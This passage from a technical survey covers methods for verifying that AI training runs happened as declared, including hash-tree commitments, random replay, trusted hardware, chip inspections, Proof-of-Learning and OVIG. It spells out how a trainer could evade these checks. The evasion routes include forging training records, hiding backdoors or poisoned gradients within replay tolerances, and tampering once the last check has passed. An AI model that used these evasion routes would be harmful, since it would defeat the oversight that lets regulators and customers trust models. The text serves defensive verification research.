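Suppose the trainer never ran intervals 401 to 500, and the verifier asks to see interval 412. If the trainer hasn't already committed to its records, it can take some plausible weights, train honestly for 100 steps and hand over the weights from before and after. The verifier's replay will match, even though those 100 steps played no part in producing the released model. The trainer therefore has to commit to its records for all intervals before it learns which ones the verifier will pick.

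A cryptographic hash function makes this cheap. It turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Berghoff and Nguyen and colleagues both arrange the hashes in a tree. Here is one for a run with four intervals, where $R_1$ to $R_4$ are the records of the intervals, H is the hash function and the vertical bar joins two strings:

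```
                  root = H(h12 | h34)
                 /                   \
       h12 = H(h1 | h2)         h34 = H(h3 | h4)
        /          \              /          \
  h1 = H(R1)   h2 = H(R2)   h3 = H(R3)   h4 = H(R4)
```

The trainer signs and publishes only the root. To check interval 3:

1. The trainer sends the record $R_3$ and the two hashes $h_4$ and $h_{12}$.
2. The verifier computes $h_3$ from the record, then $h_{34}$ from $h_3$ and $h_4$, then the root from $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$.
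3. If the result equals the published root, $R_3$ is the record that the trainer committed to. Any change to it would have changed $h_3$, $h_{34}$ and the root.
4. The verifier replays the interval from the starting checkpoint and compares the result with the final one.

With 1,000 intervals, the trainer sends ten hashes, or 320 bytes, for each check. The verifier also needs the 120 GB starting checkpoint. If it allows for rounding, it needs the 120 GB final checkpoint too, because weights that differ in a single bit have completely different hashes.

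Berghoff's tree also covers the code, the settings, the order of the data and a hash of each data item. Without these, a trainer could wait until the intervals are sampled and then look for data that match a false update. The tree also lets the trainer keep most of its data private, since it only has to reveal the items used in the sampled intervals.

The intervals must also join up. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol doesn't yet require this, so a scientist could commit to intervals from one run and submit the model from another. To prevent this, each record can include hashes of its starting and final checkpoints. The verifier then checks that each interval starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the released model. The verifier can do this for every interval because it requires no replay. A trainer who skipped work must then have at least one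 interval whose final weights don't follow from its starting weights.

### Draws that a cheat can't predict

A commitment helps little if the trainer can guess the sample. If the verifier always replayed every fiftieth interval, the trainer could tamper with the others without risk. A trusted verifier can draw the sample in private after receiving the root. If outsiders need to be sure the draw was fair, Nguyen and colleagues suggest using public randomness that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

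If the verifier waits until the end of the run to draw intervals, the scientist must store every checkpoint, which takes 120 TB in the example. Nguyen and colleagues instead have the scientist commit after each epoch (one pass through the data), learn which of that epoch's intervals the verifier has drawn, and delete the checkpoints that aren't needed to check them. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests.

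But a fixed number of draws then creates a loophole, as they acknowledge. If the trainer knows there will be 29 draws and learns after each interval whether the verifier has drawn it, the trainer can tell when the last draw has passed. On average that happens at interval 968. The trainer can then tamper with the remaining 32 intervals without risk, and a backdoor may need only one or two.

One solution is to decide separately for each interval whether to check it, with a 2.9 percent chance of checking. The number of intervals checked then varies, usually between about 24 and 34, but any interval could be checked, and the trainer still only needs to keep recent checkpoints. The verifier must also stop the trainer from retrying. Otherwise, a trainer who learns that the verifier has drawn an altered interval could claim that a machine crashed, go back to the previous checkpoint and rerun the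 interval honestly.

Berghoff suggests that the verifier give a higher probability to intervals in which the weights or the performance changed unusually much, and Proof-of-Learning, an influential scheme from 2021, checks the largest updates. Favoring these intervals would help against a trainer who packs thousands of undeclared steps into one interval. The trainer could hide the change by spreading it over neighboring intervals, but would then have to alter more of them. A rule based only on size would miss an attacker who makes small changes, so I would use it in addition to a random sample.

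### Limiting what an unchecked step can do

Random sampling is weak against a single alteration, so some systems try to make single alterations useless. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, combine random checks with tight gradient clipping. Their system uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's owner can't change the program or its data. Such hardware is much slower than a GPU, so it only does the cheap parts of each step:

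1. The protected processor picks the batch and the random numbers.
2. An untrusted GPU computes the gradient and sends it back.
3. The protected processor clips the gradient to a narrow range and updates the weights.
4. It decides at random whether to recompute the gradient itself. It can do this later, while the GPU carries on.

If no check fails, the protected processor signs the final model.

Clipping limits how far one false gradient can move the model. In the tests on CIFAR-10 images, the clipping limit was 0.0005 and the learning rate was 0.1. Ignoring momentum, a single step could move a weight by at most 0.00005. An attacker who wanted to move it by 0.01 would need 200 false gradients, and would almost certainly get caught if 10 percent of steps were checked.

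This depends on the protected processor doing the clipping, because the limit then applies to unchecked steps too. With checkpoints and a hash tree alone, the trainer does its own clipping, and an unchecked interval can contain a change of any size.

If the attacker alters a share $c$ of the steps, then $n$ random checks all miss with probability $(1-c)^n$. To catch the attacker with probability $P$, the system therefore needs

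$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-c)}$$

For $c$ = 0.5 percent and $P$ = 99.9 percent, that is about 1,400 checks, or 1.4 percent of the steps in the example run. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues also give a more demanding example, in which the attacker alters five steps in every 100,000 and a check rate of about 10 percent still gives 99.9 percent detection. That detection rate requires a run of more than a million steps, long enough to contain about 70 altered steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, checking 10 percent of them would miss all five altered steps 59 percent of the time.

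The researchers tested the system against backdoors in image classifiers. The attacker poisoned batches until the trigger worked, then stopped, and resumed if the backdoor faded. Attacks worked best when the model was already fairly accurate but the learning rate was still high. Attacks on randomly chosen steps failed. Training was 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely in protected hardware, and the tight clipping barely affected accuracy if the learning rate was suitable. However, the tests used small image models. Four poisoned batches were enough to teach the Pythia language model to switch languages, so a large language model might need a much tighter limit.

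*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar combination, without protected hardware, for volunteers who train a model together. Participants commit to their gradients, then randomly chosen participants recompute the gradients of others, and the group bans anyone it catches cheating. Until then, robust averaging limits the harm from false gradients.

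*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to private training. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence a model, partly by adding random noise to the gradients. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a motive to claim that it added noise when it didn't. An older, unprotected GPU computes the gradients, and a protected processor adds the noise and updates the weights. The processor waits until the GPU has sent its gradient, then secretly decides whether to check it, and then releases the noise.

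When the system checks 10 percent of steps, it has a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one of 50 false gradients. On language tasks, it slowed private training by 4.4 to 14.9 percent, whereas doing everything in the protected processor would have taken 8 to 9 times as long.

Fewer than 50 false gradients may well go unnoticed, so Ge and colleagues tested how much a company could gain from them. They tried three ways of steering the model towards one trained without privacy protection. With 50 false gradients, the best method raised scores by 2.3 points on one task and by less than one point on the others. But they don't claim to have tried every attack. At a looser privacy setting, 120 false gradients raised accuracy on images from 72 to 85 percent. In theory, an attacker who wanted to expose one person's data and didn't care about accuracy could also do far more damage to privacy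 than these tests suggest.

### When a deposit makes cheating unprofitable

A customer can also make cheating expensive. Suppose the trainer puts down a deposit $D$ and the customer pays the price $R$ only after the check. Cheating is worth $G$ to the trainer, and the check catches it with probability $P$. A trainer who gets caught loses both the payment and the deposit, so on average cheating loses money if

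$$P\,(R + D) > G, \qquad\text{or}\qquad D > \frac{G}{P} - R$$

For skipped work, one replay can be enough. A trainer who skips a share $f$ of a run that costs $C$ saves $fC$, and a single random replay catches this with probability $f$. The condition becomes $f(R+D) > fC$, and the $f$ cancels:

$$R + D > C$$

For example, suppose the run costs $10,000 and the price is $12,000. Skipping 10 percent of the steps saves $1,000 but carries a 10 percent risk of losing $12,000, an average loss of $1,200. No deposit is needed if the customer withholds payment until after the check. If the customer pays in advance and can't get the money back, the deposit must exceed $10,000. The customer may still want more than one replay, since a trainer willing to take the risk would go undetected nine times out of ten.

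Deposits are much less practical against backdoors. If a backdoor in one interval is worth $1 million to someone, and 29 replays catch it with a probability of 2.9 percent, the deposit would have to be about $34 million to deter them, for a $12,000 job. Even a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly losing that deposit would cost an honest trainer $34,000 on average, almost three times the price of the job. The risk of losing money also may not deter an attacker whose goal is to cause harm.

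### Training Witnesses: replay on the trainer's own machine

In the schemes described so far, the verifier replays the steps or protected hardware does it for them. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the replaying to the trainer's machine so that readers of a scientific paper can confirm how its authors trained a model without repeating the training. An attestation program runs alongside the training, replays about 1 percent of the steps and signs a record of every step. The verifier only has to check the record.

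For each step:

1. The program records a short summary of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the update.
2. The trainer's GPU computes the update.
3. The program records summaries of the new weights and optimizer state.
4. It combines these entries with the earlier record and secret material, and computes a random number from the result. With a probability of 1 percent, the number calls for a replay.
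5. If so, the program restores the previous state, repeats the step with the declared code and compares the results.
6. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one with a hash.

The random number depends on the result of the step, so the trainer can't find out whether the step will be replayed before deciding whether to cheat.

Replaying a step right away has a large advantage over replaying a stored interval, because the state before the step is still in memory. In the example run, 1 percent of steps is 1,000 separate steps, which take as much computing to replay as ten intervals. If the trainer skipped 10 percent of the run, replaying ten intervals would expose it 65 percent of the time, while replaying 1,000 separate steps would practically always do so.

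To summarize the weights quickly, Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, then hash the product, called a sketch. For example, if a row has weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and the fixed matrix is a single column with 0.5 in every entry, the sketch of the row is 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 5. If a cheat adds 0.1 to one weight, the sketch becomes 5.05. To keep it at 5, the cheat must also change at least one other weight, for instance by subtracting 0.1 from it. In general, with $l$ random columns, a change to a row that leaves its sketch intact must involve at least $l+1$ weights.

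On a replayed step, the program compares the sketch of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. The single weight is meant to catch changes that the sketch misses, but it guarantees very little. If the sketch has 20 columns, it can miss a change to as few as 21 weights. In a model with 2 billion weights, one random pick would hit one of those 21 about once in 100 million replays.

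The case for the sketch therefore rests mainly on experiments. Liu and Sharma took a model with 100 million weights and searched for changes that would alter its output on some texts, preserve it on others and leave the sketch unchanged. The sketch detected every attempt they report. In some attempts they allowed only changes that would not have affected the sketch in exact arithmetic, so those were presumably detected through rounding errors, which seems a fragile basis for security.

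In tests of undeclared data, the system caught nearly all attacks that were large enough to poison a model, and the detection rates matched the theory. It noticed added, removed and swapped data, whereas an earlier statistical method often missed additions. These attacks were spread evenly over the run, however, which makes them easy to catch. At a 1 percent check rate, the chance of catching $n$ altered steps is $1-0.99^n$:

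- 1 altered step: 1 percent
- 4 altered steps: 4 percent
- 250 altered steps: 92 percent
- 1,000 altered steps: more than 99.99 percent

With a check rate of 1 percent, a trainer who alters one step passes 99 percent of the time on the first attempt, and one who alters 250 steps needs about 12 attempts on average. The check rate therefore doesn't support Liu and Sharma's further claim that a cheat who kept restarting would need about 100 full training runs to pass. The protocol instead prevents restarts by having the verifier register each attempt in advance and count an abandoned one as a failure.

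For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The replays should account for only about one percentage point of the 19% increase in time. In a smaller test, most of the extra time went into copying the optimizer state out of the GPU and writing the record. If the example run also took up to 1.19 times as long, the trainer would need up to 790 extra GPU-hours, compared with 120 for a verifier who replays 29 intervals. In return for the trainer's extra work, the verifier needs no GPU. The record contains hashes of short stretches of text, so the verifier can also check whether a particular passage, such as a test question, was in the training data.

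The scheme's security depends on the attestation program, which runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma's proofs assume that nobody can forge the program's behavior. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could ensure this, but to save time their implementation instead scrambles the program's code to make its secret keys hard to extract. A trainer who extracted the keys could sign a record of a run that never happened, and the verifier might never detect the forgery because it would have no stored checkpoints to replay.

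The evidence that the scrambling works is thin. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to forge a record, but it had not succeeded after eight hours. They describe this as a minimal exercise rather than a full security audit, and a motivated trainer could spend months on the problem.

### SciCheck: what statistics catch and what only replay catches

Checking a run by looking for oddities in its gradients, without replaying anything, would take even less compute. Nguyen and colleagues tested this together with replay on three kinds of small network with up to 500,000 weights. The scientist reports a few statistics for each step, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. The verifier trains a reference model under the same plan and compares the two sets of statistics.

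The most useful statistic measures how far the entries of a gradient agree in sign. It is the square of their average divided by the average of their squares. For the entries 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the average square is 4.5, so the statistic is 4/4.5 = 0.89. If an attacker flips the sign of one of the 2s, the average falls to 1 while the squares stay the same, and the statistic drops to 0.22. In general, flipping a share $s$ of the signs multiplies it by about $(1-2s)^2$:

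- 10 percent flipped: 64 percent of the honest value remains
- 30 percent flipped: 16 percent remains
- 50 percent flipped: almost nothing remains

The verifier rejected runs whose value fell below 40 percent of its own. This caught every run with 30 or 50 percent of the signs flipped. When 10 percent were flipped, it caught no runs on two kinds of network and 29 percent of runs on the third. A separate anomaly detector could also distinguish runs with many wrong labels from honest ones, at least on two of the three networks.

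Fabricated runs, however, were hard to detect. In these runs, the scientist stopped training early and filled in the remaining statistics with slightly altered copies of earlier, genuine ones. Given one fabricated and one honest run, each of the three detectors ranked the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The statistics also would not expose a scientist who tampered with training but reported numbers from a separate honest run.

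Replay doesn't rely on the scientist's own numbers. The verifier replayed ten segments of 50 steps each. All runs with flipped signs or wrong labels failed, because the tampering affected every step. For fabricated runs, the results were close to the sampling formula:

| Share of the run never computed | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
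| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 percent figure represents 22 of 45 runs. In 21 of them, the draw included none of the fabricated segments. In the other, the verifier replayed an altered segment but didn't detect the change, because the scientist had computed the first 35 of its 50 steps and the remaining error was smaller than the verifier's tolerance.

The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once. The replays took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the verifier also had to train a reference model for as long as the scientist trained theirs. The anomaly detector and the calibration of the tolerance added to the total. In the example run, training a reference model would take 4,200 GPU-hours, while 29 replays take 120.

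The statistics added very little for their cost. Replay alone was as accurate as replay combined with the statistics on two kinds of network, and slightly more accurate on the third, where the statistics led to extra false alarms. The statistics make sense mainly when the scientist has kept no checkpoints, so replay is impossible.

### Looking for runs that nobody declared

All of these checks start from a run that the trainer has declared. A government that restricts large training runs also has to find the undeclared ones. Shavit proposes to do this by sampling chips:

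1. Software built into each AI chip saves a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days.
2. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the saved hashes and look for signs of physical tampering.
3. For each hash, the owner must present the record of a training run that produced those weights.
4. The inspectors check the record by replaying parts of it on a computer cluster that both sides trust, so that the owner's data and model stay secret.

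The saved hash commits the owner to specific weights, even though the owner didn't choose to make that commitment. To hide a forbidden run, the owner has to invent a permitted one that produces exactly the same weights.

The number of inspections follows from the same reasoning as the number of replays. Shavit considers a run of $10^{25}$ operations, roughly the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Spread over a year, it would occupy about 314 H100 chips. If the owner has 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen one has a 0.314 percent chance of being among them, and a 95 percent chance of having saved at least one hash in the past month. For a 90 percent chance of finding the run, inspectors need

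$$\frac{\ln(0.1)}{\ln(1 - 0.00314 \times 0.95)} \approx 770$$

inspections a year. To cover 10 million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors would be enough, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Shavit presents this as a list of problems to solve, not a finished design. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The built-in software also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. The hardest problem may be detecting invented training records. Researchers have already found ways to fool the original Proof-of-Learning check, and a government with something to hide might spend more on a false record than on the training itself. Shavit suggests that owners commit to their settings and data before a run starts, when they can't yet know which weights the chips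 will save. But it's unclear whether this works for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run.

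## Telling rounding error from cheating when a step is recomputed

An honest replay rarely gives exactly the same numbers as the original run, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept. A trainer whose cheating stays below that limit will pass no matter how many intervals the verifier replays.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore changes nothing:

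$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounded sum, though in training the difference is usually small. For example, adding 1, 0.00000005 and 0.00000005 from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gives 1, because each small number is less than half the gap between 1 and the next 32-bit number. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.00000012.

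Every entry of a large matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU splits each sum among many small processors and then combines their partial results. The order of addition depends on the chip and on the kernel, the small program that carries out the operation, so it can differ between GPU models. It may also vary between runs on the same GPU if the GPU adds partial results as they arrive.

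Rounding differences grow from step to step, because each step starts from slightly different weights and computes a slightly different gradient. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) measured this growth by replaying the training of a small image-recognition network, which takes 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and batches. It compared the differences with the distance between two networks trained independently from different random weights. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with intervals of 100 steps.

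| Steps replayed from a saved state | Largest honest error, compared with the distance between unrelated networks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.3% |
| 78,000 (the whole run) | 96% |

A replay of the whole run therefore ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated network would be. On a larger network with a harder task, the error after 100 steps was already 33 percent, so a verifier can't reuse one training run's tolerance for another.

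PyTorch has a deterministic mode that removes some of the variation. For the small network, it reduced the 96 percent to 57 percent, but it slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. It didn't help with the larger network. ByteDance has since obtained identical bits with almost no overhead, but only on matching hardware, and a verifier may have different GPUs. Unless both sides set up exact replay, the verifier needs a tolerance.

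### Proof-of-Learning: a limit on the distance between weights

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who trained a model, and to check the work of untrusted machines in shared training. In their scheme, Proof-of-Learning, the trainer keeps a record of:

- the weights after every $k$ steps;
- the data items in each step, with a hash of them;
- the settings, such as the learning rate and the optimizer.

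With AdamW, the record would also need the two running averages. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it, so someone who steals the model later can't copy the record and claim to have been first.

The verifier then works as follows:

1. It tests whether the starting weights look like a fresh random draw. Without this test, a thief could start from the stolen model, train it for a few more steps and present those steps as the whole history. In the experiments, the small network's weights stopped looking random after about seven steps.
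2. It measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighboring checkpoints.
3. In each epoch, it picks the few intervals with the largest moves and replays them.
4. It accepts an interval if the replayed weights $W'$ are close enough to the recorded weights $W$:

$$\lVert W' - W \rVert \le \delta$$

The distance is usually Euclidean (straight-line). If the recorded weights are 0.50 and 0.20 and the replay gives 0.53 and 0.24, the distance is $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$.

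To set the tolerance $\delta$, the verifier first runs some honest replays and notes the largest error. It also measures $d_{\text{ref}}$, the distance between unrelated networks. The tolerance has to lie between the two:

$$\text{largest honest error} < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

For the small network with 100-step intervals, this allows any value from 3.3 to 100 percent of $d_{\text{ref}}$. A value near 3.3 percent leaves the least room for cheating, but it might reject an honest trainer whose hardware the verifier hadn't tested.

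Checking only the largest weight changes saves computation and works well against crude forgeries. For example, a thief might briefly train a new network and then attach the stolen model to the end of that training record. The join appears as a single weight change, which in the experiments was about as large as the distance between unrelated networks. Replaying the largest change in each of the 200 epochs would find it, while replaying 200 random steps would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

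Jia and colleagues noted that a forger who knows how many moves the verifier will check can get around this rule by including that many large but genuine ones. They suggested checking more moves, also checking some chosen at random, or testing the model's performance along the way.

### How a forger can exploit the tolerance

The tolerance turned out to be a bigger problem. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05, and a weight moves from 0.50 to 0.51 in the record but from 0.50 to 0.49 in the replay. The results differ by only 0.02, so the verifier accepts the step, even though the weight moved in the opposite direction. If every recorded move is much smaller than the tolerance, a record can lead from random-looking weights to a stolen model even if no training followed that path.

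Zhang and colleagues used this weakness to forge records for the same networks that Jia and colleagues had tested. Honest training took 78,000 gradient computations. Forging a record took 31 for each step in it, but the record could contain far fewer steps than honest training. On the small network, a little over 1,000 steps were enough to pass, so the forgery took about 40 percent as many gradient computations as honest training. A variant that handled many steps at once should have saved much more, but the GPU had too little memory for the full saving.

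Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included all the designers of Proof-of-Learning, disputed part of this result in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that the forgery worked only with long intervals and a loose tolerance, and pointed out that the verifier, not the forger, should choose both. They also found a forgery that needed less computation and didn't depend on the interval length. It took at most the computation of about one forward pass per interval, while an honest step takes about three. With intervals of 100 steps, that is roughly 0.3 percent of the computation for honest training.

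This second forgery passed even when the verifier replayed every interval. Full recomputation is therefore no protection if the tolerance is badly chosen.

Fang and colleagues also confirmed the weakness in the selection rule. They assumed that the verifier would replay the five largest moves in each epoch, and they could always make it pick five genuine ones. If each interval is a single step and an epoch has 390 steps, their formula puts the attacker's computation at about 1.04 forward passes per step, compared with 3 for honest training. Selecting steps at random removes this weakness but not the one in the tolerance.

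For the tolerance, they proposed scaling it to the size of the move. If $g$ is the recorded move and $g'$ the replayed one, the verifier accepts the interval when

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \cdot \min(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert)$$

In the earlier example, both moves have size 0.01 and differ by 0.02. With $\alpha = 1$ the limit is 0.01, so the verifier now rejects the step. This rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, but with $\alpha = 1$ it still allows the two moves to point almost 60 degrees apart. A smaller $\alpha$ is stricter but rejects more honest replays. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet prove any such tolerance secure, because a proof would need a precise model of how hardware noise affects training.

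Zhang and colleagues instead suggested a tolerance that shrinks during training, because rounding errors in honest training are usually larger at the start. They expected forgers to adapt by claiming smaller weight updates later.

The forgers in these papers could choose the data or the settings to suit their invented checkpoints. A customer who pays for training can remove most of that freedom by fixing the data, their order and the learning rate before the run.

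The errors that the tolerance still allows in each interval can add up, because every replay starts from the trainer's own checkpoint. The small network's run has 780 intervals of 100 steps. If the trainer shifted the weights by 3.3 percent of $d_{\text{ref}}$ in the same direction every time, and training undid none of it, the total would be 26 times the distance between unrelated networks. Training would probably undo much of this, but the total error over a whole run could still be large even if the tolerance for each interval is small.

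### Checking what the model has just memorized

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, responded to these forgeries with two additional safeguards.

Requiring the trainer to hash the entire dataset together with a number of its choice makes it much harder to invent data that fit a false record. The hash determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single bit in one document changes both. A forger therefore can't tailor a document to the weights it will update, because those weights aren't known until the dataset is final.

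The other safeguard uses the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. For a data item $d$ and weights $W$, the memorization score is

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out data} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the average loss on held-out data is 3.10 and the loss on the item is 3.02, the score is 0.08. In experiments with the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, the average score for a stretch of data was highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on it, then gradually fell. Invented checkpoints didn't show this peak.

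The scores also give an upper limit on how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. The verifier measures how much each item's score rose during the interval and sets a threshold that 10 percent of the held-out items fall below. Skipped items should behave like held-out ones, so about 10 percent of them should also fall below the threshold. If only 2 percent of the interval's declared data does, the trainer can have skipped at most about 2/10, or 20 percent. On GPT-2, this method could distinguish honest intervals from ones where the trainer had skipped 5 percent.

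All of this takes only forward passes on a small sample of the data, so the verifier can test every interval and replay just the suspicious ones. Choi and colleagues put the cost at 1.3 percent of training. They assume that the verifier samples 1 percent of the data and that a forward pass costs a third as much as a training step. The figure corresponds to about four loss computations per sampled item:

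$$4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

In the example run, that would be about 55 GPU-hours, plus any replays.

The memorization test can't detect added data, because the verifier can only test documents it knows about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50 percent more text to one interval, the memorization scores looked normal, but the weights moved further than usual, which could prompt a replay. The researchers acknowledge that modest additions in a few intervals would go undetected, and that their method can't yet find backdoors. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

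*OVIG* later tried a version of the memorization test against a trainer who steers the model towards chosen wrong answers. The manipulation succeeded in 86 percent of cases, the same as with no check.

### OVIG: comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG*, from June 2026, returns to replay but measures the difference in another way. The system is meant for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the data, settings and tolerance in advance, and the trainer commits to its checkpoints before learning which intervals a committee of verifiers will draw. Each member of the committee then does the following for every interval in the sample:

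1. It replays the interval from the trainer's starting checkpoint.
2. It computes the gradient on one batch twice, first with its own final weights and then with the trainer's.
3. It subtracts one gradient from the other, entry by entry, and sorts the differences by size.
4. It compares these sorted differences with a boundary at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. It does this for the absolute differences and again for the differences relative to the size of each entry.
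5. It accepts the interval only if every value is within the boundary.

The committee thus computes both gradients itself and doesn't rely on any that the trainer recorded.

Why gradients? For a small difference $\Delta W$ in the weights, the difference between the gradients is approximately

$$g(W + \Delta W) - g(W) \approx H\,\Delta W$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Take the toy loss $50a^2 + \frac{1}{2}b^2$, whose gradient is $(100a,\ b)$. Shifting either weight by 0.01 gives the same distance between weights. But shifting $a$ changes the gradient by 1, and shifting $b$ changes it by only 0.01. A gradient comparison is therefore much more sensitive to changes that affect the loss strongly.

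However, the method may miss changes that hardly affect the gradient on the chosen batch, which might include a backdoor. The developers limit their claims to what they call gradient-visible deviations.

Checking percentiles catches differences that a single distance would miss. Suppose a gradient has 10,000 entries and an honest replay changes each by 0.001. The total distance is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.001^2} = 0.1$. A cheat who changes a single entry by 0.1 produces the same distance, but the largest difference is 100 times the honest one, so the gradient fails the check at the 100th percentile.

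This advantage shrinks if the committee looks at only some of the entries. In one test, sampling 200,000 of 24.9 million entries cut the percentile calculation from 7.3 to 0.04 seconds and barely changed the boundary. But a sample of that size would include any particular entry less than 1 percent of the time.

### Setting the boundary on ten GPUs

Setting the boundary between rounding error and cheating requires first running honest training on different hardware. *OVIG* used nine Nvidia GPU models and one AMD model. For each gradient entry, it took the largest difference between any two honest results, then calculated the percentiles of these maximums. For actual use, it multiplies the boundary by three as a safety margin.

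A short calibration at the start of training seems to be enough. The developers set the boundary using the first 100 steps and tested it on the next 3,000 honest ones. Even without the safety margin, it wrongly rejected at most 0.43 percent of them. Rounding differences between honest computations are largest in the early steps, so a boundary set there keeps false rejections low later. It is also probably looser than it needs to be for most of the run, which would let larger alterations pass the check.

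The developers then applied the boundary, with its safety margin, to training runs that differed from the calibration run:

- With other GPUs, it rejected no honest intervals.
- With other layers or longer inputs, it rejected at most 0.1 percent.
- With another dataset, it rejected up to 1.1 percent.

The average was 0.055 percent. These rates are per interval, so the chance of a false rejection grows with the number of intervals checked. If one verifier's false rejections are independent, an honest trainer has a 1.6 percent chance of failing at least one of 29 checks at the average rate, and a 27 percent chance at a rate of 1.1 percent. If the verifier replayed all 1,000 intervals of the example run, the chance would be 42 percent even at the average rate. A majority vote should reduce these numbers, provided the committee members don't all make the same error.

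### The attacks OVIG faced

The tests used a language model with 4 billion weights (Qwen3-4B), an older text model, an image classifier and an image generator. The developers of *OVIG* altered 200 of 1,000 intervals with each of four kinds of cheating:

- leaving out one of the ten small batches that make up a step;
- using an old gradient instead of computing a new one;
- calculating in 16 bits when the specification calls for 32;
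- changing the input, for example by altering one token or 10 percent of the pixels.

The committee's check caught every altered interval and rejected no honest ones. In tests with one-step intervals, the gradient differences were typically 700 to 2.4 million times the boundary, depending on the model and the attack, so careless shortcuts are easy to distinguish from rounding.

A trainer who knows the boundary is harder to catch. In a further test, the trainer added a second gradient that pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as the boundary allowed. The targets were 100 examples that the model had answered correctly but by a narrow margin. With no check, the push changed the answer in 86 percent of cases for Qwen3-4B and in all cases for the older text model and the image classifier. With OVIG's boundary, the push changed no answers. At one-step intervals, the boundary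 limited the push on Qwen3-4B to about one millionth of full strength, while a limit on the distance between weights allowed a push about 100 times as strong.

These are good results, but each manipulation lasted only 100 steps. If pushes of one millionth of a full-strength step accumulated over the 100,000 steps of the example run, they would add up to a tenth of a full-strength step. The developers accept pushes of up to about one ten-thousandth when they choose an interval length, which would add up to ten full-strength steps, more than the four poisoned batches that taught Pythia to switch languages. The comparison is rough, because many tiny pushes may well be less effective than a few large ones, but the experiments don't rule out slow manipulation.

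So far the evidence for OVIG comes from its own developers. Proof-of-Learning's designers tested several forgeries in 2021 and found none that worked, but another team published a working one the same year.

### What OVIG costs and leaves uncovered

*OVIG* calculates how much computation verification adds to a run of one million steps that fine-tunes 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. With intervals of 2,000 steps, a committee of five and 5 percent of the intervals checked, the increase is 14.3 percent, excluding calibration.

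The 14.3 percent figure looks low. If replaying a step took as much computing as training it, five members who each replay 5 percent of the steps would add 25 percent to the run's computing. In the example run, that would be about 1,050 GPU-hours, compared with about 600 at 14.3 percent.

Short intervals require much more computation because the committee has to load checkpoints, check hashes and compare gradients for each one. Checking 5 percent of the intervals added 29 percent to the computation when each interval was 100 steps long. With single-step intervals, training and verification together took 16 times as much computation as training alone. Lengthening the intervals from one step to 2,000 also reduced the stored records from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB.

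OVIG works only if most of the committee is honest, because a dishonest majority could approve anything. The boundary must also be calibrated honestly, since secretly widening it would let cheating through and narrowing it could make honest trainers lose their deposits. The committee is supposed to check the calibration, so this check depends on the same honest majority. The boundary may also stop being valid after a large change in the model, software or hardware.

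Third, the developers exclude attacks on the optimizer state. If a trainer made the 10,000-fold edit to AdamW's average of squared gradients just before saving a checkpoint, the weights would still be correct, so the two gradients would agree as closely as in an honest run. OVIG includes a step that compares the optimizer states, but its overhead estimate and its tests with changed settings used plain gradient descent, which has no optimizer state. A verifier of the example run would need a separate tolerance for AdamW's two averages. A 10,000-fold change should be easy to tell from rounding, but a change of a few percent might not be.

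### Interval length, storage and tolerance in the example run

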